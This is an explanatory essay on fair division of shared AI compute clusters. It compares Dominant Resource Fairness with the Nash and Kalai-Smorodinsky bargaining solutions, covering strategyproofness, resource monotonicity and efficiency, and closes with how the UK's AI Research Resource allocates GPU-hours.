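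Another simple rule is to add up each developer's percentages of all the resources and equalize the totals, but this can give a developer a reason to leave. Suppose a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory, each of A's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB, and each of B's needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. A then runs 15 tasks and B runs 20, and each developer's percentages add up to about 86. But A gets only 43% of each resource, and it could run 17.5 tasks with half the cluster to itself.

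### How DRF divides a cluster

A developer's dominant resource is the one its tasks use the largest fraction of, and its dominant share is the fraction of that resource it receives. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) raises all dominant shares together until a resource runs out.

In the standard example, the cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU.

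If A and B each have a dominant share of x, A runs 4.5x tasks and B runs 3x. Together they use 13.5x CPUs and 21x GB of memory. The CPUs run out first, when x is 2/3.

| Developer | Tasks if it had the whole cluster | Tasks under DRF | CPUs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 12 GB |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 GB |

The remaining 4 GB of memory stay idle because neither developer can run anything without CPUs.

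On a running cluster, the scheduler can approximate this division by repeatedly giving free resources to whoever has the smallest dominant share. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes a faster method that calculates the result in advance instead of going through every step.

If every developer has the same dominant resource, DRF simply splits that resource equally. When that resource is GPUs, for example, each developer gets an equal share of the GPUs and the CPUs and memory to go with them.

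### Why this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky division

Suppose one task takes at most a fraction D of any resource. With the whole cluster to itself, the developer could run 1/D tasks. If it actually runs t tasks, its dominant share is

t × D = t / (1/D),

which is the number of tasks it runs divided by the number it could run alone. Equal dominant shares are therefore equal fractions of each developer's best possible payoff, provided that payoffs count tasks and nobody gets anything without an agreement.

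If A runs y tasks and B runs z, the constraints y + 3z ≤ 9 and 4y + z ≤ 18 define the feasible set. The ideal point is (4.5, 3), and the line from (0, 0) to it leaves the set at (3, 2).

Meskar and Liang likewise describe DRF as a Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in *MAGIKS*. Ghodsi, Eric Friedman, Scott Shenker and Ion Stoica had already explored the connection in their 2011 manuscript, *Strategyproofness, Leontief Economies and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*. According to Parkes and colleagues, the manuscript relates the division of resources under Leontief preferences to bargaining theory and introduces a family of weighted versions of DRF, assuming that everyone needs some of every resource.

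The two rules can differ if we change the assumptions:

- **Fallbacks.** If A could run one task on its own machines, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give it about 3.4 tasks on the cluster. DRF ignores the fallback and still gives it 3.
- **Diminishing returns.** If B's payoff were the square root of the number of tasks it runs, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give B fewer tasks. DRF would give it the same 2.
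- **Limited work.** When B can use at most half of a single uniform pool, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds. DRF gives each developer half, because it measures shares against the whole pool and not against what B can use.
- **Resources that someone does not need.** If A needs no memory at all, it can keep adding tasks after the memory has run out. DRF then lets A continue, which makes it the leximin solution applied to dominant shares.

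In the first three cases, an operator may well prefer DRF. It does not reward private hardware, penalize caution, or take machines from A when B becomes able to use more than half the pool.

The fourth case causes a sudden jump in the allocation. In an example from Parkes and colleagues, one developer needs the first resource and a tiny amount of the second, while two others need the second and a tiny amount of the first. DRF gives each developer about half of its dominant resource, which leaves about half of the first resource idle. If the tiny needs fall to zero, the first developer gets all of the first resource.

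### Efficiency, fair shares and envy

Most of DRF's properties have short proofs if everyone needs at least a little of every resource.

DRF is efficient because it stops only when some resource has run out. Nobody can then run more tasks without taking that resource from somebody else.

DRF also has the fair share guarantee, so nobody does worse than with an equal split of every resource. With n developers, an equal split gives each a dominant share of 1/n. DRF can always raise dominant shares to at least 1/n, because at that level no developer uses more than 1/n of any resource. In the example, half the cluster would let A run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, and both run more under DRF.

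No user envies another user's resources. To run more tasks with user B's resources, user A would need more of A's dominant resource than it has now. But B's share of that resource is at most B's dominant share, which equals A's dominant share.

DRF satisfies population monotonicity for the same reason as the plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution: when a developer leaves, the others can still keep their old division, so their common share cannot fall. The result no longer holds when some developers don't need every resource. In an example from Blue and colleagues, one job needs only CPUs, one needs CPUs and memory equally, and two need only memory. The first job gets two-thirds of the CPUs. When one of the memory jobs finishes, the job that needs both resources speeds up and takes more CPUs, and the first job's share drops to half.

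Parkes and colleagues extend DRF to developers who contributed different amounts to the cluster. If A supplied two-thirds of the machines in the 9-CPU example, its dominant share is twice B's, so A runs about 4.2 tasks and B about 1.4. Using only their own machines, A could run 3 tasks and B could run 1.

### Why lying about needs does not help

DRF is also strategyproof, meaning that no developer can run more tasks by misreporting its needs. Parkes and colleagues prove this in two cases. If a false report lowers the common dominant share or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of its true dominant resource than it would have by reporting truthfully. If the false report raises the share, everyone else takes more of the resource that runs out under truthful reporting, which leaves less of it for the liar.

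Under the Nash solution, a user can gain by overstating its needs. Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with the equal-budget market, which gives the Nash division when needs come in fixed proportions. In the 9-CPU example, this market uses all of both resources, with A running 4.09 tasks and B running 1.64. But if B claims that its tasks need 2 GB instead of 1 GB, it gets enough CPUs and memory to run 1.8 tasks.

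This manipulation is closely related to individual monotonicity. Suppose B's tasks need 2 GB each, and B then rewrites its software so that they need only 1 GB. B's options have improved, and A's best possible payoff is still 4.5 tasks. But under the Nash solution, B drops from 1.8 tasks to 1.64, which violates the axiom. When B lies, it is pretending that it never improved its software. Under DRF, B gets 2 tasks in either case.

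With Leontief preferences, any individually monotonic and scale-invariant bargaining solution is strategyproof. Suppose a developer submits a false report. We can rescale the reported task until it needs at least as much of every resource as a true task, and exactly as much of one of them. By scale invariance, this does not change the division. If the developer receives resources for t reported tasks, it can run exactly t true tasks. The developer's options are at least as good with its true needs as with the reported ones, and the others' possibilities without it are the same. By individual monotonicity, an honest report would therefore have given it at least t tasks.

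The other developers can still lose when one developer's software improves. If A halves its memory needs to 2 GB per task, it could run 9 tasks alone instead of 4.5. DRF then gives A 4.5 tasks and B 1.5, which is half a task less than B had before and exactly B's fair share.

Ghodsi and colleagues conjectured that DRF was the only reasonable rule that is strategyproof and has the fair share guarantee. But *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Bei, Li and Luo, 2022) describes a family of rules that satisfy both conditions and are also efficient and envy-free.

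### What fairness costs in total output

DRF can perform badly if we measure total welfare as the sum of everyone's dominant shares. Suppose there are four resources and 100 developers. Four of the developers are specialists who each need only one resource, different for each specialist, and the other 96 need all four resources equally. Giving each specialist all of its resource produces a total of 4. DRF gives everyone a dominant share of 1/97, for a total of about 1.03.

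In examples like this one, DRF achieves only about 1/m of the highest possible total, where m is the number of resources. Parkes and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee more than this if it has even one of three properties: the fair share guarantee, envy-freeness or strategyproofness. The fair share guarantee limits the total here because it entitles the 96 generalists to 96% of every resource.

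The proof for strategyproofness starts with n developers who all need every resource equally. Only a few of them can get a large bundle. If any of the others could get one by claiming to be a specialist, it would have a reason to lie, so a strategyproof rule must keep its bundle small even when it makes that claim. With enough developers, there is a case where a group of real specialists, one for each resource, still gets almost nothing.

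This comparison is somewhat unfair to DRF because the division with the highest total leaves 96 people with nothing. Bei and colleagues instead compare each rule with the best division that has the fair share guarantee and prevents envy. With two resources, that division can still produce almost twice as much as DRF.

*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) closes most of this gap. In one of its examples, A and B mainly need the first resource and C mainly needs the second. For each unit of its dominant resource, A needs 0.4 units of the other, while B and C each need 0.2.

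| Rule | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | C's dominant share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Lou and Luo's rule | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.58 |
| Best fair division | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.61 |

Their rule is strategyproof and also has the other three properties. With n developers, the best fair total is at most 1 + 1/n times the rule's total, so with 20 developers the difference is at most 5%. The rule's total also stayed close to the best fair total in tests based on records from a Google cluster. But the improvement reduces A to its bare fair share, because A's tasks use more of the second resource than B's do. DRF treats all three developers equally, so an operator would have to decide whether 16% more output justifies treating them unequally.

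With three or more resources, this choice mostly disappears. Lou and Luo prove that no strategyproof rule with the fair share guarantee has a better worst case than DRF, even with lotteries. Another team independently proved the three-resource case for rules without lotteries, and both teams developed their proofs with help from AI. Since an AI cluster has at least GPUs, CPUs and memory, the two-resource rule will help only if one of these is never scarce.

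### Tasks that cannot be split

A training job that needs 64 GPUs may not run on 32. Parkes and colleagues show that DRF can waste capacity when tasks can't be divided. Suppose each of developer A's tasks takes 10% of a pool and each of developer B's takes 40%. DRF gives each developer half the pool, but B can use only 40%, and A could have run another task with the remaining 10%.

No rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also provide the fair share guarantee. Suppose A and B each have one task that needs slightly more than half the pool. An efficient rule has to run one of them, say A's. If B then claims that its task needs exactly half, the fair share guarantee requires the rule to serve B. A's task no longer fits, so B gets the whole pool and can run its real task.

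Some envy is also unavoidable, because when two developers each have a task that needs the whole pool, one of them gets nothing. Parkes and colleagues therefore allow envy as long as it disappears when we take the resources for one task away from the envied developer. But no rule that meets even this weaker condition can be both efficient and strategyproof. If two developers' tasks each take a third of the pool, one developer gets two tasks and the other gets one. The second developer can then claim that its tasks take only a sixth, and the rule has to give it two-thirds of the pool.

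They give up strategyproofness and propose a rule called SequentialMinMax, which satisfies the other three conditions. It allocates one task at a time, choosing the recipient so that the largest dominant share held by any developer afterward is as small as possible.

This is close to serving whoever has the smallest dominant share, but the results can differ. Suppose each of A's tasks takes 30% of the pool and each of B's takes 16%. With half the pool, A could run one task and B three. If the scheduler always serves the smallest share, A has 30% and B has 32% after three tasks. A is served next and rises to 60%, which leaves 8%, too little for B's third task. SequentialMinMax instead compares the shares A and B would have after their next task. B would have 48% and A would have 60%, so it serves B first, and B ends up with four tasks and A with one.

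A cluster also consists of many separate machines, and a job may have to choose one. Meskar and Liang study users who each pick a server and share it with its other users. If each server uses the Nash solution, in some cases every arrangement leaves at least one user wanting to move. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, users eventually stop moving. Each user's number of tasks is then the number it could run alone divided by the server's load, which is the total demand for that server's most crowded resource. Users therefore move only to a server whose load will be lower than their current server's, even after they join, and this cannot go on forever. Some envy remains, since three identical users on two servers can't all be equally well off, but no user could run more than twice as many tasks with another user's resources.

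### When jobs arrive at random

The properties above all concern a fixed group of users. In *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, Bonald and Roberts (2014) argue that these properties are the wrong test, because jobs constantly arrive and finish and users mainly care about how long theirs take. They recommend proportional fairness, which here gives the Nash division.

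They mainly object that DRF counts resources that are not scarce. In the 9-CPU example, only the CPUs run out, while 4 GB of memory stay idle. A still gets just 3 CPUs because it uses a lot of memory, whereas DRF would give it half the CPUs if memory were unlimited.

Bonald and Roberts simulated a cluster with two kinds of jobs. One kind needs ten times as large a fraction of the CPUs as of the memory, and the other needs the reverse. When three-quarters of the jobs were CPU-heavy, proportional fairness ran the memory-heavy jobs much faster than DRF did, with practically no slowing of the CPU-heavy ones. Their formulas show that as the CPUs approach full load, the memory-heavy jobs run about ten times as fast. The advantage was smaller when the two kinds were equally common.

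They also think that strategyproofness matters less in practice, because under proportional fairness a user can't reliably gain from a lie without knowing what the others need. In one of their examples, a job that exaggerates its needs by a third gets 12.5% more done against one rival, but about 6% less against another. They then simulated a permanent job among others that came and went, using lies that would have been best against one, two or five rivals. None of these lies helped on average.

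This argument is convincing for a cluster with thousands of short jobs from strangers, but weaker for a few AI developers who share a cluster for months and know roughly what the others are training. These developers are much closer to the fixed group in which lying works. Nikolaevskiy, Lukyanenko and Gurtov (2017), in *Nash Bargaining Solution Allocation is Not Suitable for Datacenter Jobs*, also found that users can gain by misbehaving under the Nash solution when jobs need resources in fixed proportions.

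Blue and colleagues have since worked out how slow DRF can be in the worst case, without assuming anything about when jobs arrive. They compare the sum of all completion times under DRF with the sum under an ideal schedule, one made with advance knowledge of how long each job will take.

For example, suppose there are four resources. Ten jobs need only the first, ten only the second, and so on, and another 20 jobs need all four. Each job takes one hour if it gets all of every resource it needs. DRF runs all 60 jobs at the same speed, so they all finish after 30 hours. If the scheduler runs the 40 specialized jobs first, four at a time, and then the other 20 one by one, the average job finishes after 10.5 hours and the last finishes after 30.

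In the worst case, DRF's total grows with the square root of the number of resources, while for proportional fairness it stays within a fixed multiple of the ideal. This supports Bonald and Roberts when there are many resources, as when each network link counts as one. The proven limit for DRF is about 7.5 times the ideal with two resources and 9.3 times with three, and about half that if all the jobs are there from the start. The best general limit for proportional fairness is 27 times the ideal. These are only upper limits, so they don't show that DRF is faster with few resources, but there is also no proof that it would be much slower.

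## Does adding compute help every developer?

Under DRF, some developers can end up worse off when the operator adds hardware to the pool. Resource monotonicity is the property that nobody loses when physical resources are added. Ghodsi and colleagues considered it as a property for cluster rules, but DRF does not have it. DRF does guarantee that the remaining developers don't lose when someone leaves, as long as everyone needs at least a little of every resource.

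Individual monotonicity does not imply resource monotonicity, because it does not protect A when new hardware raises only B's best possible payoff.

### Four times as many CPUs

In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Suppose the operator buys 27 more CPUs but no memory. If A runs y tasks and B runs z, the limits are now

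y + 3z ≤ 36 for CPUs and 4y + z ≤ 18 for memory.

With the whole cluster to itself, A could still run only 4.5 tasks before running out of memory, while B could run 12 instead of 3.

DRF, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution here, gives both developers the same fraction x of these numbers. A runs 4.5x tasks and B runs 12x, and together they use 40.5x CPUs and 30x GB of memory. The memory runs out first, when x is 0.6, so B runs 7.2 tasks and A runs 2.7, down from 3 before the purchase.

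The Nash solution maximizes y × z. When memory is the only scarce resource, this product is largest if each developer uses half of the memory. With 9 GB each, A runs 2.25 tasks and B runs 9, using 29.25 CPUs in total. A ran about 4.09 tasks before, so it loses almost half of its output.

We can also apply the egalitarian solution with tasks as the common unit, so that both developers run t tasks. The original CPUs allow 4t ≤ 9, so t is 2.25. After the purchase, the memory allows 5t ≤ 18, so t is 3.6. Both developers gain, but B gets much less than its fair share, because it could run 6 tasks with half of the new cluster.

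| Rule | A with 9 CPUs | B with 9 CPUs | A with 36 CPUs | B with 36 CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (DRF) | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Nash | 4.09 | 1.64 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Equal task counts | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Equal split of each resource | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6 |

Under DRF, A gains from the first few extra CPUs, reaching a peak of about 3.5 tasks when the cluster has nearly 16. It falls below its original 3 tasks only when the cluster has more than 27. Both developers are short of CPUs until that peak, after which only memory is scarce. With 36 CPUs, almost 12 are idle. But each extra CPU still raises the number of tasks B could run alone, so the equal-fractions rule keeps moving memory from A to B.

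### Why no efficient rule can protect everyone

In *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), Hervé Moulin and William Thomson proved that no rule can always combine efficiency, the fair share guarantee and resource monotonicity. To prove this with the same cluster, suppose a rule had all three properties, and consider two ways of expanding the original 9 CPUs and 18 GB.

- If the operator doubled the memory to 36 GB, A could run 4.5 tasks with half the cluster, so the rule would have to give it at least that many. This would leave 4.5 CPUs, enough for 1.5 of B's tasks. Since extra memory must not hurt B, B can have had at most 1.5 tasks in the original cluster.
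- If the operator instead raised the number of CPUs to 36, B's fair share would be 6 tasks, which need 6 GB. The other 12 GB would let A run 3 tasks, so A can have had at most 3 in the original cluster.

But 3 tasks for A and 1.5 for B use only 7.5 of the original 9 CPUs and 13.5 of the 18 GB. Both developers could run more tasks, so the rule is not efficient.

Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, reports that the conflict remains even if each developer is guaranteed only what it could do with some fixed percentage of the pool, however small. For example, suppose the guarantee is 10%, the cluster has 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 10 GB, and each of B's needs 10 CPUs and 1 GB. If the memory grew to 1,000 GB, A would be guaranteed 10 tasks, which would leave 90 CPUs, enough for B to run 9. Since adding memory must not hurt B, B can run at most 9 tasks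 in the original cluster. The same reasoning with added CPUs limits A to 9. But if each ran 9 tasks, 1 CPU and 1 GB that both developers could use would be idle.

This version of the proof works only if the developers have very different needs. To rule out a 1% guarantee, each developer's tasks would have to use about 100 times as much of one resource as of the other. So the proof does not rule out a small guarantee for a consortium whose members have fairly similar needs.

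Moulin and Thomson also showed that efficiency and resource monotonicity together conflict with the fairness condition that no developer should get more of every resource than another. Equal task counts can violate this condition badly. If A's tasks need twice as much of every resource as B's, A gets two-thirds of every resource.

Splitting every resource equally and forbidding trades satisfies the fair share guarantee and resource monotonicity, but wastes resources. In the original cluster, each developer runs a third more tasks under DRF than under an equal split.

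### A yardstick that stays fixed

Thomson describes a family of efficient rules under which no developer loses when the pool grows. The operator chooses a fixed bundle of resources, such as a standard machine with 1 CPU and 2 GB. It then measures each developer's allocation by the number of standard machines that developer would find equally useful, and raises these numbers together.

Each of A's tasks needs two standard machines because of the memory it requires, and each of B's needs three because of the CPUs it requires. In the original cluster, each developer gets the equivalent of 6 standard machines, so A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2, as under DRF. With 36 CPUs, each developer gets the equivalent of about 7.7, so A runs 3.86 tasks and B runs 2.57.

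The rules agree at first because the original cluster has the same proportions as a standard machine. When the operator buys CPUs, DRF starts measuring shares against the new cluster, while the other rule still measures them against the standard machine. Measuring against the current cluster protects fair shares, while using a fixed standard ensures that no one loses when the cluster grows.

DRF's failure seems less serious in this example because A loses 0.3 tasks, while under the fixed yardstick B gets less than half of its fair share after the operator quadruples the resource B needs most.

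An operator that wants to protect A from this particular purchase could use the old division, 3 tasks for A and 2 for B, as the new disagreement point. With the added memory, A could gain at most 1 task and B at most 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each developer half of its maximum gain, so A would run 3.5 tasks and B would run 4. But as with the cap on B, the division would then depend on when the operator added the memory. If the operator had built the larger cluster from the start, B would have 7.2 tasks.

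### One resource with diminishing returns

There is no conflict if there is only one resource and each extra machine is less useful to a developer than the last. An equal split is then efficient, and it hurts nobody when the pool grows. According to *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also hurt nobody if there are two people and one good, but both can when there are two or more goods.

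For example, suppose a cluster grows from 100 machines to 150, and A can use all of them but B can use only 100. Each developer's payoff is the number of machines it uses. With 100 machines, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each developer 50. With 150, the Nash solution gives each 75, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 90 and B 60.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the developers' payoffs, so it divides machines such that one more machine would raise either developer's payoff by the same percentage. With diminishing returns, this percentage falls as a developer gets more machines. If the pool grew and A got fewer machines, B would have to get more. An extra machine would then raise A's payoff by a higher percentage than B's, so moving machines from B to A would increase the product. The Nash solution therefore doesn't give either developer fewer machines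 when the pool grows. The same argument works for any number of developers.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, suppose again that the pool grows and A gets fewer machines. A's best possible payoff has not fallen, so A now gets a smaller fraction of it. B lacks only the machines A has, so B now lacks fewer. Those machines are also worth less to B, because the pool is larger and returns diminish. B therefore gets a larger fraction of its best possible payoff, which contradicts the rule that both get the same fraction.

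With three developers, the machines that B does not get no longer all go to A, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can leave a developer worse off when the pool grows. Suppose A gets a payoff of 1 per machine and can use up to 100. B and C each get 5 per machine for their first 50 machines and 1 for each one after that. With a pool of 200 machines, each developer gets about 67 machines and two-thirds of its best possible payoff. If the pool grows to 300, B and C get about 118 machines each, but A drops to about 64.

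Diminishing returns also matter. A large training run may need a minimum number of machines, so its returns don't always diminish. Suppose B's model cannot run on fewer than 120 machines. In a cluster of 100, A uses every machine. If the operator adds 20 more, both rules let the developers take turns with the whole cluster, and A's average falls from 100 machines to 60.

### Machines that can replace each other

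The proof of the 1988 theorem uses resources that are useful only together. Other resources can replace each other. For example, a developer's software may run on several kinds of chips at different speeds. If an hour on each kind has a fixed value to the developer, whatever else it has, economists call its utilities additive.

The results for the two rules change when utilities are additive. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, proved that the Nash solution is resource monotonic in this case. It is also efficient and has the fair share guarantee, so the three properties are compatible. The leximin solution, applied to rescaled payoffs, is efficient and has the fair share guarantee but is not resource monotonic.

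The example has three people and three goods, which we can think of as batches of different chips. The operator then adds a fourth batch that one of the three people, A, cannot use.

| Developer | Value of batch 1 | Value of batch 2 | Value of batch 3 | Value of new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before the new batch arrives, both rules give each developer its favorite batch, for a payoff of 3 out of a possible 5. Afterward, the obvious choice is to keep this division and let B and C share the new batch, as the Nash solution does. A still has 3, and B and C each have 5.

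But B and C could now get 9 each if they had everything. Their payoffs have risen from 3 to 5, while their fractions of the best possible payoff have fallen from 60% to about 56%. A still has 60%, so leximin requires A to compensate them. If A gives each of them a fraction s of batch 1, the fractions are equal when

3(1 − 2s) / 5 = (5 + s) / 9.

This gives s = 2/59, so A keeps only 55/59 of its favorite batch. A's payoff falls by about 0.2 because the operator bought chips that A can't use. The transfer also lowers total payoff, since the transferred chips are worth three times as much to A as to B or C.

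This problem can arise only with three or more developers. With two, the rescaled leximin solution is also resource monotonic, as Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues note in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016). They also warn that the Nash solution's resource monotonicity doesn't extend to chores. When three or more people divide unwanted tasks, such as maintenance shifts, no efficient rule can both guarantee fair shares and ensure that nobody loses when there is less work to do.

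Under the Nash solution, no developer loses when the operator adds machines. The solution gives each machine to a developer whose payoff it raises by the highest percentage. Suppose some developers did lose, and take the group with the largest percentage loss. Because their payoffs have fallen, each machine would now raise them by a higher percentage than before, and this percentage has grown by a larger factor than it has for anyone outside the group. The group must therefore still hold all the machines it had before. Its members could then return to their old division of those machines and all be better off, which contradicts the efficiency of the Nash solution.

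The argument assumes that a machine's value to a developer does not depend on what else the developer has. In the 9-CPU cluster, extra memory would be useless to B without more CPUs. Once CPUs are plentiful, memory is the only thing B lacks, and the Nash solution raises B's memory from less than 2 GB to 9 GB.

The Nash solution left B worse off after the partition upgrade, even though utilities were additive. This is consistent with the result above because the operator only regrouped existing machines. Resource monotonicity protects developers when the operator buys hardware, but it does not cover improvements in scheduling or software.

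The pool can grow without hurting any developer even if utilities are not exactly additive. Thomson notes that this is true of a market with equal budgets if a higher price for one resource never reduces demand for another and a larger budget never leads anyone to buy less of anything. He also describes a rule by Moulin, based on the Shapley value, for developers who can pay each other. It gives each developer the amount it adds, on average over all possible orders of joining, to the most that the group could achieve with the whole pool. This rule is resource monotonic if more of one resource makes extra units of the others less valuable.

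### What happens to a flexible developer

A disadvantage of the Nash solution with additive utilities is that it can give little credit for flexibility. Suppose there are three batches of 100 chips. Developers A, B and C can each use only one batch, each a different one, while developer D can use all three equally well.

The Nash solution gives A, B and C three-quarters of their batches and D the remaining quarter of each. D gets exactly its fair share, while the others get three times theirs. Under the rescaled leximin solution, D splits each batch equally with the other developer that can use it, so every developer gets half of its best possible payoff.

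Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept this as a valid objection to the Nash solution, but they think leximin gives D too much. D gets half of every batch, even though four developers own the pool equally. The chip counts support their view. Each developer has 75 chips under the Nash solution, while under leximin D has 150 and the others have 50 each.

### Dividing calendar time and whole machines

Time on a cluster can also vary in value, since a week just before a launch may be worth more than a week after it. This resembles cake-cutting, in which people divide a single resource whose parts they value differently. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) proved in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* that the Nash solution is resource monotonic and population monotonic in this setting. It also prevents envy and gives each of n people what they consider at least 1/n of the total value.

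The Nash solution belongs to a family of rules that maximize a sum of some increasing function of everyone's payoffs. Some of these rules use the raw payoffs, and others use each person's payoff as a fraction of the value of the whole cake. The Nash solution is the only rule in the family that is resource monotonic and also guarantees everyone 1/n of the value.

Scale invariance helps explain this result, since the Nash solution gives the same division with raw payoffs as with fractions. Other rules require a choice of scale. For example, leximin with raw payoffs is resource monotonic but does not guarantee 1/n of the value. With fractions, it guarantees 1/n but is not resource monotonic.

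Some familiar procedures can leave a person worse off when the resource grows. In cut-and-choose, one person cuts the resource into two pieces and the other picks one. In one of Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's examples, Alice and Bob divide a strip of land 5 units long. Alice prefers the east, and Bob mainly wants the land around 3.5. Alice cuts at 3, so Bob can take an eastern piece worth about 7.5 to him. When the strip grows to 6 units, Alice cuts at about 3.65, which splits the land Bob wants, and his better piece is worth only about 6.1.

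The result for the Nash solution assumes that a developer can receive several separate blocks of time. If every developer needs one unbroken block, fair shares and efficiency conflict with resource monotonicity, as they do with population monotonicity.

Another problem arises if the operator can only assign whole machines or whole weeks. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) points out that the Nash solution is then no longer resource monotonic in general. For example, suppose the operator has two weeks to assign, the first worth 4 to A and 3 to B, and the second worth 1 to A and 2 to B. The Nash solution gives A the first week and B the second. The operator then adds a third week, worth 3 to A and nothing to B. The largest product of payoffs is now 3 × 5, which requires giving A only the new week and B the other two, so A's payoff falls from 4 to 3.

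If the developers could split the weeks, A's payoff would rise from about 3.3 to 4.8, and B's from 2.5 to about 3.6. Brandl and colleagues also describe a case in which whole units don't cause this problem. If each developer either can or cannot use a machine, and values all the machines it can use equally, the Nash solution is resource monotonic and gives the same result as leximin applied to the number of usable machines each developer receives.

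### Should the rule look only at payoffs?

To apply the theorems about growing pools, we need to know what the developers are dividing, but de Clippel's examples showed that very different problems can produce the same graph of payoffs. Roemer criticized the standard theory for assuming that such problems must lead to the same payoffs, even if the people in them differ in resources, preferences or skills.

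*Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) shows that this assumption can even rule out a fifty-fifty split. Suppose A gets half of its total value from the first quarter of a single pool, while B needs three-quarters of the pool to get half of its total value. With the right numbers in between, the graph of possible payoffs is the same triangle as for two developers whose payoffs equal their shares. Any efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on payoffs must then give each developer a payoff of 0.5, which means a quarter of the pool for A and three-quarters for B. An equal split would give A a payoff of 2/3 and B a payoff of 1/3.

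In another of their examples, B's technology gets worse and A's gets better. At first, A's payoff equals its share, and B gets 0.75 from half the pool. Afterward, A's payoff per machine doubles, and B's payoff equals its share. The feasible set is larger, so strong monotonicity requires that B not lose. But if the developers keep an equal split, B's payoff falls to 0.5. To restore it to 0.75, the operator would have to give B three-quarters of the pool, even though B's loss came only from the decline in its own technology.

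Roemer therefore studied rules that start from the actual resources and preferences. He proved that five axioms together lead to the egalitarian solution: efficiency, symmetry, continuity, resource monotonicity and an axiom about resources that only one person wants. On a cluster, the last axiom would mean that if some machines can run only A's software, the operator can assign those to A first, and bargaining over the rest will lead to the same result as bargaining over everything at once.

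Chen and Maskin point out that the axiom, though it sounds reasonable, implies that only payoffs matter on the problems Roemer considers. His theorem therefore brings back the assumption he criticized.

Chen and Maskin avoid this axiom by including production in their model. Two people divide inputs, and each uses their share to produce output with their own technology. This is a good description of developers who divide machines but care about the models they train. Chen and Maskin require efficiency, equal payoffs for developers with identical payoff functions, and technological monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when either developer's technology improves. They prove that only the egalitarian solution satisfies all three.

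The proof starts from the efficient division that gives both developers the same payoff, v. Chen and Maskin construct a problem in which the developers have identical technologies and (v, v) is still efficient, so the rule must choose it. They then change the technologies in steps until they reach the original problem. At each step, the technologies either only improve or only get worse, and (v, v) stays efficient. Each developer must get at least v if the technologies improve and at most v if they get worse, so efficiency leaves (v, v) as the only possible choice.

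With one resource and diminishing returns, an equal split also satisfies the three conditions. It fails under increasing returns, because both developers can then do better by taking turns with the whole cluster. The theorem also rules out starting from the equal split and sharing any further gains equally. A consortium that wants efficiency and technological monotonicity in every case therefore needs a common unit here too.

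Chen and Maskin suggest a way to do this without directly comparing the developers' well-being. Each developer could imagine its best outcome under any possible technology, and the operator could set that outcome's payoff to 1. Like the standard machine, this yardstick stays fixed when technology improves. The operator can inspect a standard machine, but it would have to rely on each developer to report the best outcome that developer can imagine.

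## How are shared compute pools divided today?

The national compute pools in the UK and the US award time to the proposals that reviewers rate highest. Ai2 and Runway, two organizations that develop AI models, instead give each of their teams a budget or quota on a shared cluster. Neither the UK pool's published rules nor the announcements about the US pool mention a bargaining solution or a monotonicity axiom. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, cites the paper that introduced DRF, but for a story about users who put infinite loops in their code to make their machines look busy, so the citation doesn't show that Ai2's scheduler uses DRF. We can still compare each pool's practice with what the axioms require.

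### Who gets time, and who decides

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers. The most powerful, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs. Researchers at universities, companies and other UK organizations can apply for GPU-hours, but not for funding. Officials from the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the government's science department make the final decisions on applications.

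The smallest awards come through the Gateway route. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, which is equivalent to less than two hours on all of Isambard-AI. Staff briefly review applications and sort them into three tiers. They serve the top tier first, giving priority to people who have never used AIRR and drawing lots if necessary.

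The *AI open access call* of summer 2026, which was for larger projects, had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, or about two months of the entire machine. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. They also had to review up to five of each other's proposals, rating each from one to five stars. Officials then again used tiers and drew lots.

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's early operation for the government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that capacity was sufficient during the period studied, when 43 universities ran 414 projects. But the evaluators saw signs that capacity was starting to limit use, as Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, gave start-ups access.

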